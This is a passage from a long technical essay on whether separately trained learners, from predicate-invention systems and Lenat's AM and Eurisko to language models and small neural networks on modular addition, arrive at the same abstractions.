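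The guarantee holds partly because SIFT keeps every predicate that fits. In Blocksworld with three actions, it keeps "on the table", "clear" and "on". It also keeps "on" with its arguments reversed, and a relation that is true when either of two blocks is on the other. For the sliding-tile puzzle it keeps 26 predicates, while the original description has two that change. A learner designed to produce a small library would have to choose among these predicates and would face ties again.

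Restrictions on the candidates also affect which predicates are learned. A SIFT candidate must take its arguments from different positions in an action, so SIFT can't form `odd(X,X)` and excludes Bonet and Geffner's strange predicate.

The two methods agree better on Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The description that Bonet and Geffner picked at random from six successful ones has four changeable predicates, which cover the room the robot is in, which gripper holds which ball, whether a gripper is occupied, and whether a ball is absent from a room. If we ignore negation and argument order, all four are among the six that SIFT keeps. Four predicates picked at random from the 43 candidates SIFT tested would include, on average, only about 0.6 of those six. The agreement is well above chance even though the algorithms and their inputs differed. However, both methods use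 STRIPS, and Geffner worked on both, so the agreement could depend on the language.

### How much the actions reveal

SIFT also benefits a lot from the way people describe actions. An action that slides a tile must name the tile, its current position and its next position, so whoever writes the action has already decided which objects matter.

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, study what happens when actions name fewer objects. They use the example of an agent that delivers packages on a grid:

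| Actions | What the learner must observe | Predicates it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| `move(from, to)`, `pick(package, cell)`, `drop(package, cell)` | Only the actions | Agent's position, package positions, what the agent holds |
| `move(to)`, `pick(package)`, `drop()` | Only the actions | The same three |
| `right()`, `up()`, `pick(package)`, `drop()` | The agent's position and which cells are adjacent | Package positions, what the agent holds |
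| `right()`, `up()`, `pick()`, `drop()` | Also any package in the agent's cell, with at most one per cell | What the agent holds |

With the actions in the second row, the learner has to infer the missing objects. It first invents a predicate for the agent's position, which is true of only one cell at a time. It can then use that cell as the missing argument of `pick` and `drop` to work out where the packages are.

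The 2026 paper proves a separate guarantee for each level of observation. If the learner sees only actions, some set of extended traces will lead it to an equivalent domain under these conditions:

- Every effect changes something.
- The agent can always return to the initial state.
- The dependencies between predicates and missing arguments contain no loops, so the learner can work them out one at a time.
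- The longest chain of dependencies is no longer than a limit set in advance.

If the learner observes some predicates, the last two conditions apply only to the dependencies that remain once those predicates are removed. A third theorem allows most observed predicates to be visible only for objects involved in the currently possible actions, but predicates that identify a missing object on their own, such as the agent's position, must be fully visible. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

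"Equivalent" here means two domains accept and reject the same sequences of actions. Equivalent domains can contain different predicates, but extending each to its maximal description gives the same result up to renaming. The comparison ignores predicates that no action changes, such as adjacency between cells.

### Predicates chosen for fast planning

Robots must handle continuous quantities such as positions and angles. In bilevel planning, a high-level planner chooses a sequence of abstract steps, and a lower-level process finds the exact movements. The predicates group the continuous states into the abstract states that the high-level planner uses.

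Silver and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, choose predicates that should make planning fast and successful. This goal differs from finding the shortest description or keeping everything that fits the data. Testing each set of predicates directly would take too long, because it would involve training neural networks and then planning with them, so they use demonstrations to estimate how long planning would take. Two different sets of predicates could make planning equally fast, and changing the planner could change which set is best.

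The invented predicates can also be hard to identify, with names such as `P2_1` in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025). A reader can partly work out their meaning from the actions that use them. For example, dropping an object requires `P2_1` and `P2_2`, which earlier actions such as walking and gazing make true. Researchers could compare two learners' predicates by checking which actions need or change them. But two predicates could play the same part in a plan and still be true in different states, so a full comparison would also need to test them on the robot's actual states.

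### Inventions from language models

Language models can supply both a predicate and a familiar name for it. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses knowledge from such models to help find predicates for robots. Two models may suggest the same predicate because they were trained on similar text.

Yu and colleagues tried to limit this effect when they tested ADVENT, their system for inventing predicates with language models. They disguised poker hands as trains, turning each card into a carriage, its suit into a shape and its rank into a load number. When they asked the language model what the data represented, it identified a well-known puzzle about trains and didn't mention poker. When they used neutral names such as X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> instead, the model identified poker immediately.

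The ADVENT experiments tested seven language models on nine types of card hand, with five runs each. The logic program learner on its own couldn't learn any of the nine when the cards had no fixed order. With predicates from the language models, it found the correct rule in 58% of trials, and in 80% when ADVENT also ran each proposed predicate on examples and showed the model the results. The success rate was 67% without access to predicates and rules from earlier tasks.

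The system reuses predicates it has already invented. In poker, for example, it invented a predicate for one pair that detects two cards of the same rank. For a straight, it then invented a predicate that checks that the highest rank is four above the lowest and calls the pair predicate to check that no rank appears twice. A straight flush combines the straight predicate with one for cards of the same suit.

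The first of these inventions also depended on the choice of examples. A full house contains two cards of the same rank, so the duplicate-rank predicate doesn't distinguish it from one pair. The predicate was good enough because the negative examples for each hand came only from lower-ranked hands. If the negative examples for one pair had included full houses, the learner would have needed a narrower rule.

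Yu and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the final rule was correct. They didn't compare the predicates that different models invented, so an 80% success rate doesn't mean the models agreed on predicates 80% of the time. For example, one model could detect a straight from its highest and lowest cards, while another could check that every card except the highest has a successor. Yu and colleagues present their examples in poker terms, so the published predicate names don't show which words the models chose for the disguised task.

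*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) compares abstractions invented by a language model with ones written by people. Its system, TheoryCoder-2, uses GPT-4o to write abstract actions and predicates for simple games, along with code that tests whether each predicate is true. TheoryCoder-2 invented the action `moveontop` in a maze game and reused it in two other games. This action closely resembles the hand-written action `move_to`.

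Ahmed and colleagues judged the learned abstractions to be similar in quality to the handmade ones, with similar preconditions and effects. They judged this by inspection and by comparing performance, because they had no systematic way to measure an abstraction's quality. Their prompt gave the model a description of the goal and a few unrelated examples, such as an action called `eat` that makes "eaten" true. They consider these examples crucial for getting abstractions that are neither too detailed nor too broad. When another model, o4-mini, wrote its abstractions in ordinary language instead of code, it often mixed high-level steps with unnecessary detail.

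The way the researchers represented the games also affected the tests the system wrote. In one game, they first represented open and closed doors as two different kinds of object, and the system wrote tests based on the false assumption that a door would disappear from the list of objects once it was open. When they represented each door as one object that could be closed or locked, the system consistently wrote correct tests.

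## How starting language, task order and shared training data change what is learned

Researchers can find out why separate learners agree by keeping the domain fixed and changing one thing at a time. Few have done this with libraries, but some older programs and a set of experiments on people come close.

### Starting language: AM and Eurisko

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat built AM, an early program that invented its own mathematical concepts without a particular problem to solve. Lenat writes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to examine next. AM kept a list of small jobs, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing it, and worked on the most promising one.

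*Results* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, lists the jobs in one of AM's best runs, including those that led from sets to numbers. AM started with a concept of equality that required two structures to match exactly. It found very few examples, so it loosened the definition, and one of the looser versions was "same size". AM then used a heuristic to search for a standard form that would make any two structures of the same size equal. It found that replacing every element with the symbol T worked, since (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T).

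The result was a class of bags (unordered collections that allow repeats) containing only Ts. Lenat called this class "Numbers". When AM restricted its existing bag operations to this class, they became arithmetic operations. The union of bags became addition, for example, because combining (T T) with (T T T) gives five Ts. AM then produced the concepts of multiplication, divisors and primes, which are the numbers with exactly two divisors. It also generated the conjecture that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

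AM also produced the conjecture that every even number is a sum of primes, which the user named "Goldbach's conjecture". The real conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM's version, as the chapter words it, allows any number of primes, which makes it trivial, because adding 2s reaches every even number. A footnote to a later step does mention two primes, so the wording may just be loose. Either way, the human user decided that the output matched a famous idea.

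The famous results were also a small part of the output. According to *Evaluating AM* (1978), another chapter of the thesis, AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat considered about 130 of them reasonable to explore, including about two dozen that he considered significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers", such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a third.

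AM reached some concepts by more than one route. It derived multiplication in four ways, including as repeated addition, so that discovery didn't depend on a single lucky step. It found the primes both by counting divisors and by looking for numbers that aren't the product of two smaller ones. But all these routes began from the same concepts and heuristics, so they are weak evidence about what a learner with a different starting language would find.

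Lenat tested this by changing the starting concepts. When he removed equality, AM never rediscovered it and never found numbers. It explored dull variations of ordered and unordered collections instead. *Results* suggests that AM might have recovered from this loss in a longer run, since it had only about an hour of processor time. When Lenat instead added the Cartesian product, which pairs every element of one set with every element of another, AM found multiplication by a new route and explored it for longer, but otherwise behaved much as before.

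Lenat also gave AM some basic concepts from geometry, such as points, lines and triangles, without adding any heuristics. It found congruent and similar triangles, and it kept returning to a relation that Lenat named "timberline", which holds when two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite that angle are parallel. One triangle is then an enlarged copy of the other, and school geometry has a theorem about exactly this arrangement. But Lenat was surprised that the relation had no common name, and he wondered whether AM was using techniques that people don't.

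The most persuasive match is AM's definition of the numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat didn't know this concept, and only later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915. Lenat therefore can't have steered AM toward it on purpose, but he could have done so indirectly, because he took many of AM's heuristics from the habits of mathematicians, and *Evaluating AM* describes them as "compiled hindsight".

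### How much came from Lisp

AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper about AM's successor, concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs and not mathematics as such. He gives the example of a test for sets whose elements are all sets. In the notation used above, it looks like this:

```
set-of-sets   = (λ (s) (and (set? s)  (every s set?)))
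list-of-lists = (λ (s) (and (list? s) (every s list?)))
```

AM could replace `set?` with `list?` throughout a definition and get a new concept that made sense. Such small edits often worked because Lisp expresses many mathematical ideas briefly. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits produced fewer useful concepts. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can matter for long descriptions, but AM's successes came from very short definitions.

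Lenat also played down the discovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with bags, which are a natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic operations. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, looked more closely at the heuristic that produced numbers, which AM used only once. The heuristic could recognize only a few simple ways lists can differ, such as by adding or reordering elements, and it couldn't work on the concepts it produced. Haase adds that AM had only a special kind of bag, and that Lenat supplied the connection to numbers when he named it. The user also supplied efficient methods for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors during the run described above.

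No outsider could fully separate these influences. In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna objected that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown accepted that the choice of representation had been crucial and asked where the meaning of a discovered concept resides.

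The best evidence for the Lisp explanation comes from Lenat's attempt to make a program invent heuristics using the operations that had worked so well on mathematical concepts. At first, each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, both long pieces of Lisp, and the operations produced almost nothing but useless rules. Lenat's group then split the heuristics into many smaller parts, each with its own label, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. After that, the same operations produced a high proportion of useful heuristics. This is close to a controlled test of changing the language, although the work took six years and other parts of the program changed too.

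The new program, Eurisko, also received AM's original set theory concepts, with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. It repeated many of AM's results. The two programs were hardly independent, since they started with the same concepts and Lenat helped condense the heuristics.

In 1981, Lenat's program Eurisko won a war game tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships under a thick book of rules. Most players brought about 20 large, lightly armoured ships, and Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start from. After more than a thousand hours of simulated battles, it had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Lenat removed bad rules from the program every morning and claims about 60% of the credit for the win. But a similar, less extreme fleet came second. If that player worked independently, a person and a program had found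 much the same design, which is evidence that the rules of the game favoured it. Most of the other players had reasoned by analogy with real fleets, which seems to have led them away from it.

### The order of the evidence

Even learners with the same starting language and the same evidence can disagree if they see the evidence in a different order. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested this in four experiments with 570 people. Participants watched a "magic egg", marked with stripes and spots, touch a stick made of segments. The stick then changed length, and they had to work out why. The rule in two of the experiments was

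new length = stripes × old length − spots

and in the other two, the stripes and spots swapped roles. Each person saw three examples, wrote down a guess, and predicted the new length of the stick for eight unfamiliar pairs. They then saw three more examples and did the same again.

The first two experiments compared people who saw the easy examples first, where only one feature of the egg mattered, with people who saw the hard ones first. By the end, both groups had the same six examples on the screen, so forgetting can't explain the difference in their results:

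| After all six examples | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched the rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| People who described the rule | 37.8% | 6% |

Random guesses would have matched the rule about 6% of the time. If we pick one person from each group, the chance that both described the rule is about 2%, compared with 14% for two people who saw the easy examples first.

The written guesses suggest how this happened. In the easy-first group, 79% of those who noticed the multiplication in the first three examples later found the whole rule. In the hard-first group, 89% began with a complicated guess. One person proposed that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than spots, grows if there are more spots, and otherwise stays the same. Half of those with complicated guesses kept them or made them more elaborate after seeing the easy examples.

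Zhao and colleagues explain these results with a model that builds a library. Its starting language contains the number of stripes, the number of spots, the length of the stick, the numbers 0 to 3, and addition, subtraction and multiplication. The model samples possible rules, giving more weight to pieces that have been useful before. It then chooses at most three rules that fit the examples and adds them and their parts to its library. In the next round, it can use each of these as a primitive.

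Saving "stripes × length" to the library makes the search much smaller. The full rule has five symbols, each chosen from 10 primitives, so there are up to 100,000 possible sequences. With "stripes × length" in the library, the rule has three symbols, each with 11 options, so there are at most 1,331. A model given the hard examples first has nothing useful to save from them, and may save something misleading.

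A comparison model with the same primitives but no library was likely to find the rule in either order, so it couldn't reproduce the difference between the groups. The library model, by contrast, got stuck more often than people did when the hard examples came first. The version that fit best mixed in predictions from going through the examples in reverse, as participants could do by scrolling back.

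Order also affected people's choice between two rules that fitted equally well. In another condition, the last three examples all had one stripe, so people couldn't tell whether to subtract the spots before or after multiplying. With two stripes, one spot and three segments, the answer is 5 if the subtraction comes last and 4 if it comes first. In the first two experiments, 24.5% of the 106 people in this condition described the rule that subtracts last, and one person described the rule that subtracts first. The model predicts this because people had learned the multiplication first and could treat it as a single piece.

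The last two experiments reversed the order, so people learned the subtraction first. About 11 of these 126 people (8.7%) described the rule that subtracts last, compared with 25.4% of those who saw the original order. Five described the rule that subtracts first. Changing the order therefore weakened the original preference but did not clearly reverse it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people also tend to combine ideas by adding or subtracting, whatever they learned first.

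People who learn from the same course may therefore agree partly because of the course. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, so learning in the same order doesn't guarantee that people will learn the same rule.

### Chance alone

Separate learners can differ by chance even when everything else is the same. Digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, make this easy to test repeatedly. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida, the most widely used software for such experiments. An organism copies its instructions one by one, and errors sometimes replace an instruction with a random one. The organisms compete for memory and processor time, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

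Organisms can gain an advantage by computing logic functions. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a standard set of nine functions, which organisms must build from a single logic instruction, NAND. NAND returns 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. NOT takes one NAND, AND takes two, and OR takes three. The hardest of the nine is EQU, which returns 1 if its two inputs are the same and takes at least five NANDs.

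In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations from the same ancestor, which could copy itself but compute none of these functions. All 50 had the same environment, which rewarded each function with extra processor time. EQU evolved in 23 populations. If we pick two of the 50 at random, there is about a 51% chance that only one has EQU.

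The populations that succeeded didn't all have to take the same route. Lenski and colleagues found that no particular simpler function was essential as a stepping stone. The logic itself shows how this is possible, because there are at least two ways to build EQU from five NANDs:

```
through "exclusive or":
n   = (nand a b)
xor = (nand (nand a n) (nand b n))
equ = (nand xor xor)

through "or":
or  = (nand (nand a a) (nand b b))
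equ = (nand (nand a b) or)
```

The two versions of `equ` compute the same function and are equally long, but a learner that saved the intermediate steps would keep `xor` from one and `or` from the other.

In a second set of 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. Like the people who saw the easy examples first, the original populations had benefited from simpler steps. The researchers chose which steps to reward, so even the 23 successes depended on a kind of curriculum. Digital organisms don't name functions or keep a library, so their variation is only a rough guide to how much a library learner's results would depend on its seed.

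### Shared training data

Language models differ from all these learners because they have already been trained on a large amount of human writing and code. Two companies can train their models separately and still use many of the same web pages, textbooks and software packages. Some models also learn from text generated by other models. If two models define the same helper function, both may just be reproducing something from their training data.

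Open-ended questions show how strongly this common background can shape answers, because the task itself barely favours any one of them. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could easily have learned the comparison from their training data.

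Agreement is harder to interpret when questions have a correct answer. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of the questions even if their errors are unrelated, so it is more informative to compare their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models that had neither in common.

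Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Shared training data is a natural explanation, but the similarity could also arise because some questions have a wrong answer that would tempt almost anyone. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier.

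Such correlations mean that a large number of models can amount to very few independent witnesses. A standard formula from statistics gives the effective number as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between them. If 25 models had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as fewer than two independent ones. Adding more models would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is two in this case.

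These studies compared answers, but models with similar answers can still have different building blocks, as the grandparent programs showed. A direct test would compare the models' libraries. Some coding agents save scripts as "skills" to reuse later, so a researcher could give several models the same long series of tasks and apply the two-way measure of savings to the skills they keep. With ordinary tasks, however, a high score wouldn't show whether the models had discovered the same functions or remembered them from their training data.

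### Separating inheritance from discovery

One way to find out is to invent pairs of domains for which people have no vocabulary. Suppose programs in both domains rearrange rows of meaningless symbols, using the same primitives. In domain A, the solutions often reverse the order of the symbols in odd positions and leave the rest alone. In domain B, they often move each symbol in an even position to the next even position, and the last one to the first even position. The tasks look alike, and neither operation has a common name.

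Several fresh copies of each model would be assigned to each domain, and each copy would work on only one. If the tasks determine what the models invent, copies in domain A should define the reversing function and copies in domain B the moving function. If the models are mostly following habits from their training, they should write much the same helpers in both. Suppose 16 of 20 copies define the reversing function in domain A. If 15 of 20 also define it in domain B, where it is useless, the tasks explain very little of the agreement, but if only one does, the tasks explain nearly all of it.

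The researcher could also ask the models to propose helpers after seeing the primitives but before seeing any tasks. This would give a baseline for agreement inherited from training data, just as random libraries give one for chance agreement. If a learner such as DreamCoder, which doesn't train on human text, built the same functions as the language models, shared training data couldn't be the whole explanation. Random task orders and a second set of primitives would show how much of the remaining agreement came from the task order and the starting language.

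Invented names alone wouldn't hide a familiar domain, since the language model in the ADVENT experiments recognized poker despite neutral labels. The domain therefore needs an unfamiliar structure as well as unfamiliar words. Each test should also use a new domain, because models may later train on a published one.

This design is limited because someone has to plant the useful function. If every model finds it, then models can discover a shared abstraction without having read about it, but natural domains may rarely favour one abstraction so clearly. Testing that would require tasks from a source nobody designed, such as recordings from a new kind of sensor, and the researcher would then have no correct library to compare the results with.

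## Neural networks trained separately on the same task

Small neural networks are quick to train, so one study can compare hundreds that differ only in their random seeds. A network stores what it learns as numerical weights rather than as named functions, but on some simple tasks the weights carry out an algorithm that researchers can identify and test. The network's intermediate quantities then play much the same role as the functions in a library, and researchers can compare how two networks reach their answers as well as the answers themselves.

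### Clocks and pizzas

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers and scores every possible answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that many studies have found the same structure in such networks, with the numbers arranged in a circle. If there are n numbers, the number a sits at the angle 2πka ÷ n, where k is a whole number called the circle's frequency. With k = 1 the numbers appear in their usual order, and with k = 5 each number is five places beyond the previous one. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

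*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add numbers placed on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds their angles. The "pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies between the centre and 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies between the centre and 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the midpoint normally determines the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every line.

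If θ<sub>x</sub> is the angle of the number x, the scores for a candidate answer c are:

clock: cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>)

pizza: |cos((θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) ÷ 2)| × cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>)

The extra factor in the second formula is the distance from the midpoint to the centre.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to add modulo 59. Standard transformers, whose attention mechanism adjusts how much each input contributes, seemed to use the clock algorithm, while networks with fixed attention seemed to use the pizza algorithm. In one fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got only 33% of the sums right with one circle, but several circles made up for each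 other's failures, and with three it got 91% right. Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, which looked like good evidence against convergence.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, the first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm would, even in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The clock and pizza designs were about 0.02 apart on a measure of how differently their neurons respond, while a simpler network that adds its inputs was about 0.1 from each. The two designs could still differ in their output scores, where Zhong and colleagues had seen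 a clear contrast.

A fourth design, which keeps the two inputs separate, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. Each position on the torus is a pair of points, and adding them gives the matching position on the disc. The position on the torus can't be recovered from the disc, because the disc doesn't record which number came first. Similarly, `fold` can be used to define `map`, but not the other way around.

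### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where the task is to predict the result of doing one shuffle after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. The algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The simplest useful representation of the shuffles is the "sign", which is 1 if a shuffle is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. Other representations use larger matrices.

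The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two operations, a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for a followed by b.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

The sum in the last step is largest when c is the right answer, because undoing c then returns to the starting point. The sign alone narrows 120 candidates only to 60, so a network needs at least one richer representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the sum is twice the clock score.

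Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Across 50 seeds on the card shuffles, networks most often learned the sign and a representation with 4 × 4 matrices, less often learned three others, and never learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Simplicity didn't fully explain this, because networks learned another representation with 4 × 4 matrices less often, even though it performs better for weights of the same overall size.

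Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for weak universality, where networks share general principles, but against strong universality, where they share the same parts.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and disputed the proposed algorithm. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as the 24 that put a particular card in a particular position. Knowing whether each card is in each position is enough to identify a shuffle. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel to zero when the combined shuffle belongs to its coset. The networks normally replace negative values with zero, which discards half of this signal. When Stander and colleagues made negative values positive instead, accuracy stayed perfect and the error fell from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.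 Unlike the matrix account, the coset account predicts this improvement.

The choice between these accounts affects how much two runs seem to agree. Neurons that respond to the cosets of one subgroup could match either of two representations, depending on the run. Chughtai and colleagues' method would count the two cases as different circuits, while Stander and colleagues count them as the same one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then described another mechanism, the ρ-set circuit. So researchers may disagree about which abstractions a network has learned even when they can inspect every weight.

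### One scheme with different parts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses cosets to describe the clock and pizza networks with one scheme. The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a large problem into smaller ones. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

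With 59 numbers there are no exact cosets of this kind, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks instead use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that are close together on one circle. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few circles are enough to single out the answer. According to their theorem, with 59 numbers and five random frequencies, the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the highest possible score at least 90% of the time. With 59,000 numbers, 11 frequencies are enough.

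The theorem also explains why networks can succeed with different frequencies. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that when a simplified network is trained on every possible pair, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation, which for modular addition is a single frequency. Every frequency is equally likely, and the neuron settles on whichever was strongest in its random starting weights.

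There are 29 distinct frequencies for 59 numbers. If two networks each learned five at random, they would share 25/29, or about 0.9, on average, without having converged on particular frequencies. A network with 500 such neurons would almost certainly cover all 29, so any two such networks would agree completely. Learners can agree because they keep everything that works, as with SIFT's predicates.

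For some groups and networks, the task does seem to make some parts more likely than others. The card-shuffling networks clearly learned certain representations more often, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained to add with 66 numbers more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets.

If abstractions are treated as library functions, the disagreement is about whether the frequency k counts as an input. If it does, all these networks share the abstraction "the position of a number on a circle of frequency k", but if each value of k makes a separate abstraction, two networks may share none. The networks have separate copies for particular values of k and no general function that accepts k, and the researchers are the ones who notice what the copies have in common. McCracken and colleagues themselves studied only modular addition, and leave the groups between it and the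 shuffles to future work.

### Whether two AI scientists agree

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, asked whether separately trained networks would learn the same theory of physics. Their model, MASS, takes an object's position x and velocity y and predicts its acceleration. For each physical system, such as a pendulum, a small network learns a function S that turns x and y into a single number. MASS then combines x, y and the derivatives of S into 172 candidate terms. A final layer predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms. All the physical systems share this layer, so its weights have to work for all of them.

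Each of the 172 terms starts with x, y, or one of the two first derivatives of S, written S<sub>x</sub> and S<sub>y</sub>. It may then be multiplied by one or two of six other quantities, which are the second derivatives S<sub>xx</sub>, S<sub>xy</sub> and S<sub>yy</sub> and their inverses. That gives 4 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 6 × 6 = 172.

Physicists already have two theories that fit this form. In the Hamiltonian description, S is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy. In the Lagrangian description, it is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a weight on a spring, in convenient units, they look like this:

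Hamiltonian: S = ½y² + ½x², acceleration = −S<sub>x</sub> = −x

Lagrangian: S = ½y² − ½x², acceleration = (S<sub>x</sub> − S<sub>xy</sub>y) ÷ S<sub>yy</sub> = −x

The Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian both give the right answer, so data about the spring can't distinguish them. They are also closely related, because yS<sub>y</sub> − S turns the Lagrangian into the Hamiltonian. Recovering the Lagrangian from the Hamiltonian takes an integral, which isn't among MASS's operations.

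One network trained only on the spring spread its prediction over 42 significant terms, although −x alone would have been enough. Fu and colleagues then trained networks from 50 random seeds on each of several systems. The weights varied greatly, but the main pattern in the terms' contributions was strongly correlated between seeds. For the simple systems, this pattern mostly matched the true acceleration, which any two accurate networks would reproduce even if they had learned different theories. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a shared theory than it seems.

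The largest experiment used 1,000 seeds and added systems one at a time: the spring, a pendulum, gravity, a relativistic spring, and two invented systems. The average number of significant terms fell as systems were added, because a term that helped with one system often failed on another. The seed strongly affected which networks succeeded. One failed at the pendulum, another at gravity and a third at the relativistic spring, while some that failed early recovered when given harder systems.

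To classify a network's theory, Fu and colleagues approximated S as a mixture of kinetic and potential energy. They called it Hamiltonian if the two had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. With just the spring or the pendulum, over 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. From gravity onwards, they shifted towards the Lagrangian. For the harder systems, the researchers also tested how well the successful networks' terms could reproduce those of each theory (1 is a perfect fit):

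| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that AI scientists agree, and that their theories converge as the evidence grows. The drop in the number of terms supports this. But the networks already largely agreed on the Hamiltonian when the evidence couldn't favour it, so something in the set-up must have led them to it, perhaps its shorter formula. The later shift to the Lagrangian can be explained by MASS's inputs. MASS receives only velocity, but the Hamiltonian formula needs momentum, which isn't proportional to velocity in the relativistic systems. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the shift isn't very surprising, because their coordinates favour the Lagrangian.

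They also chose the 172 terms, which include everything needed for both theories. As in DreamCoder's physics experiment, people had already largely decided which quantities matter. The experiment tests which known theory a network will settle on, but it can't show that separate learners would invent either one from a different starting language. The "scientists" were also all networks of the same design, and they relied more on S<sub>x</sub> and y when the harder systems came first.

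### Dictionaries for a large model

Researchers can't read a complete algorithm out of a large language model, so they often look for its parts with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a dictionary of features from the first network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the autoencoder describes each set of activations as a sum of a few features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. Like a library learner, an autoencoder is trained to find reusable parts that give short descriptions.

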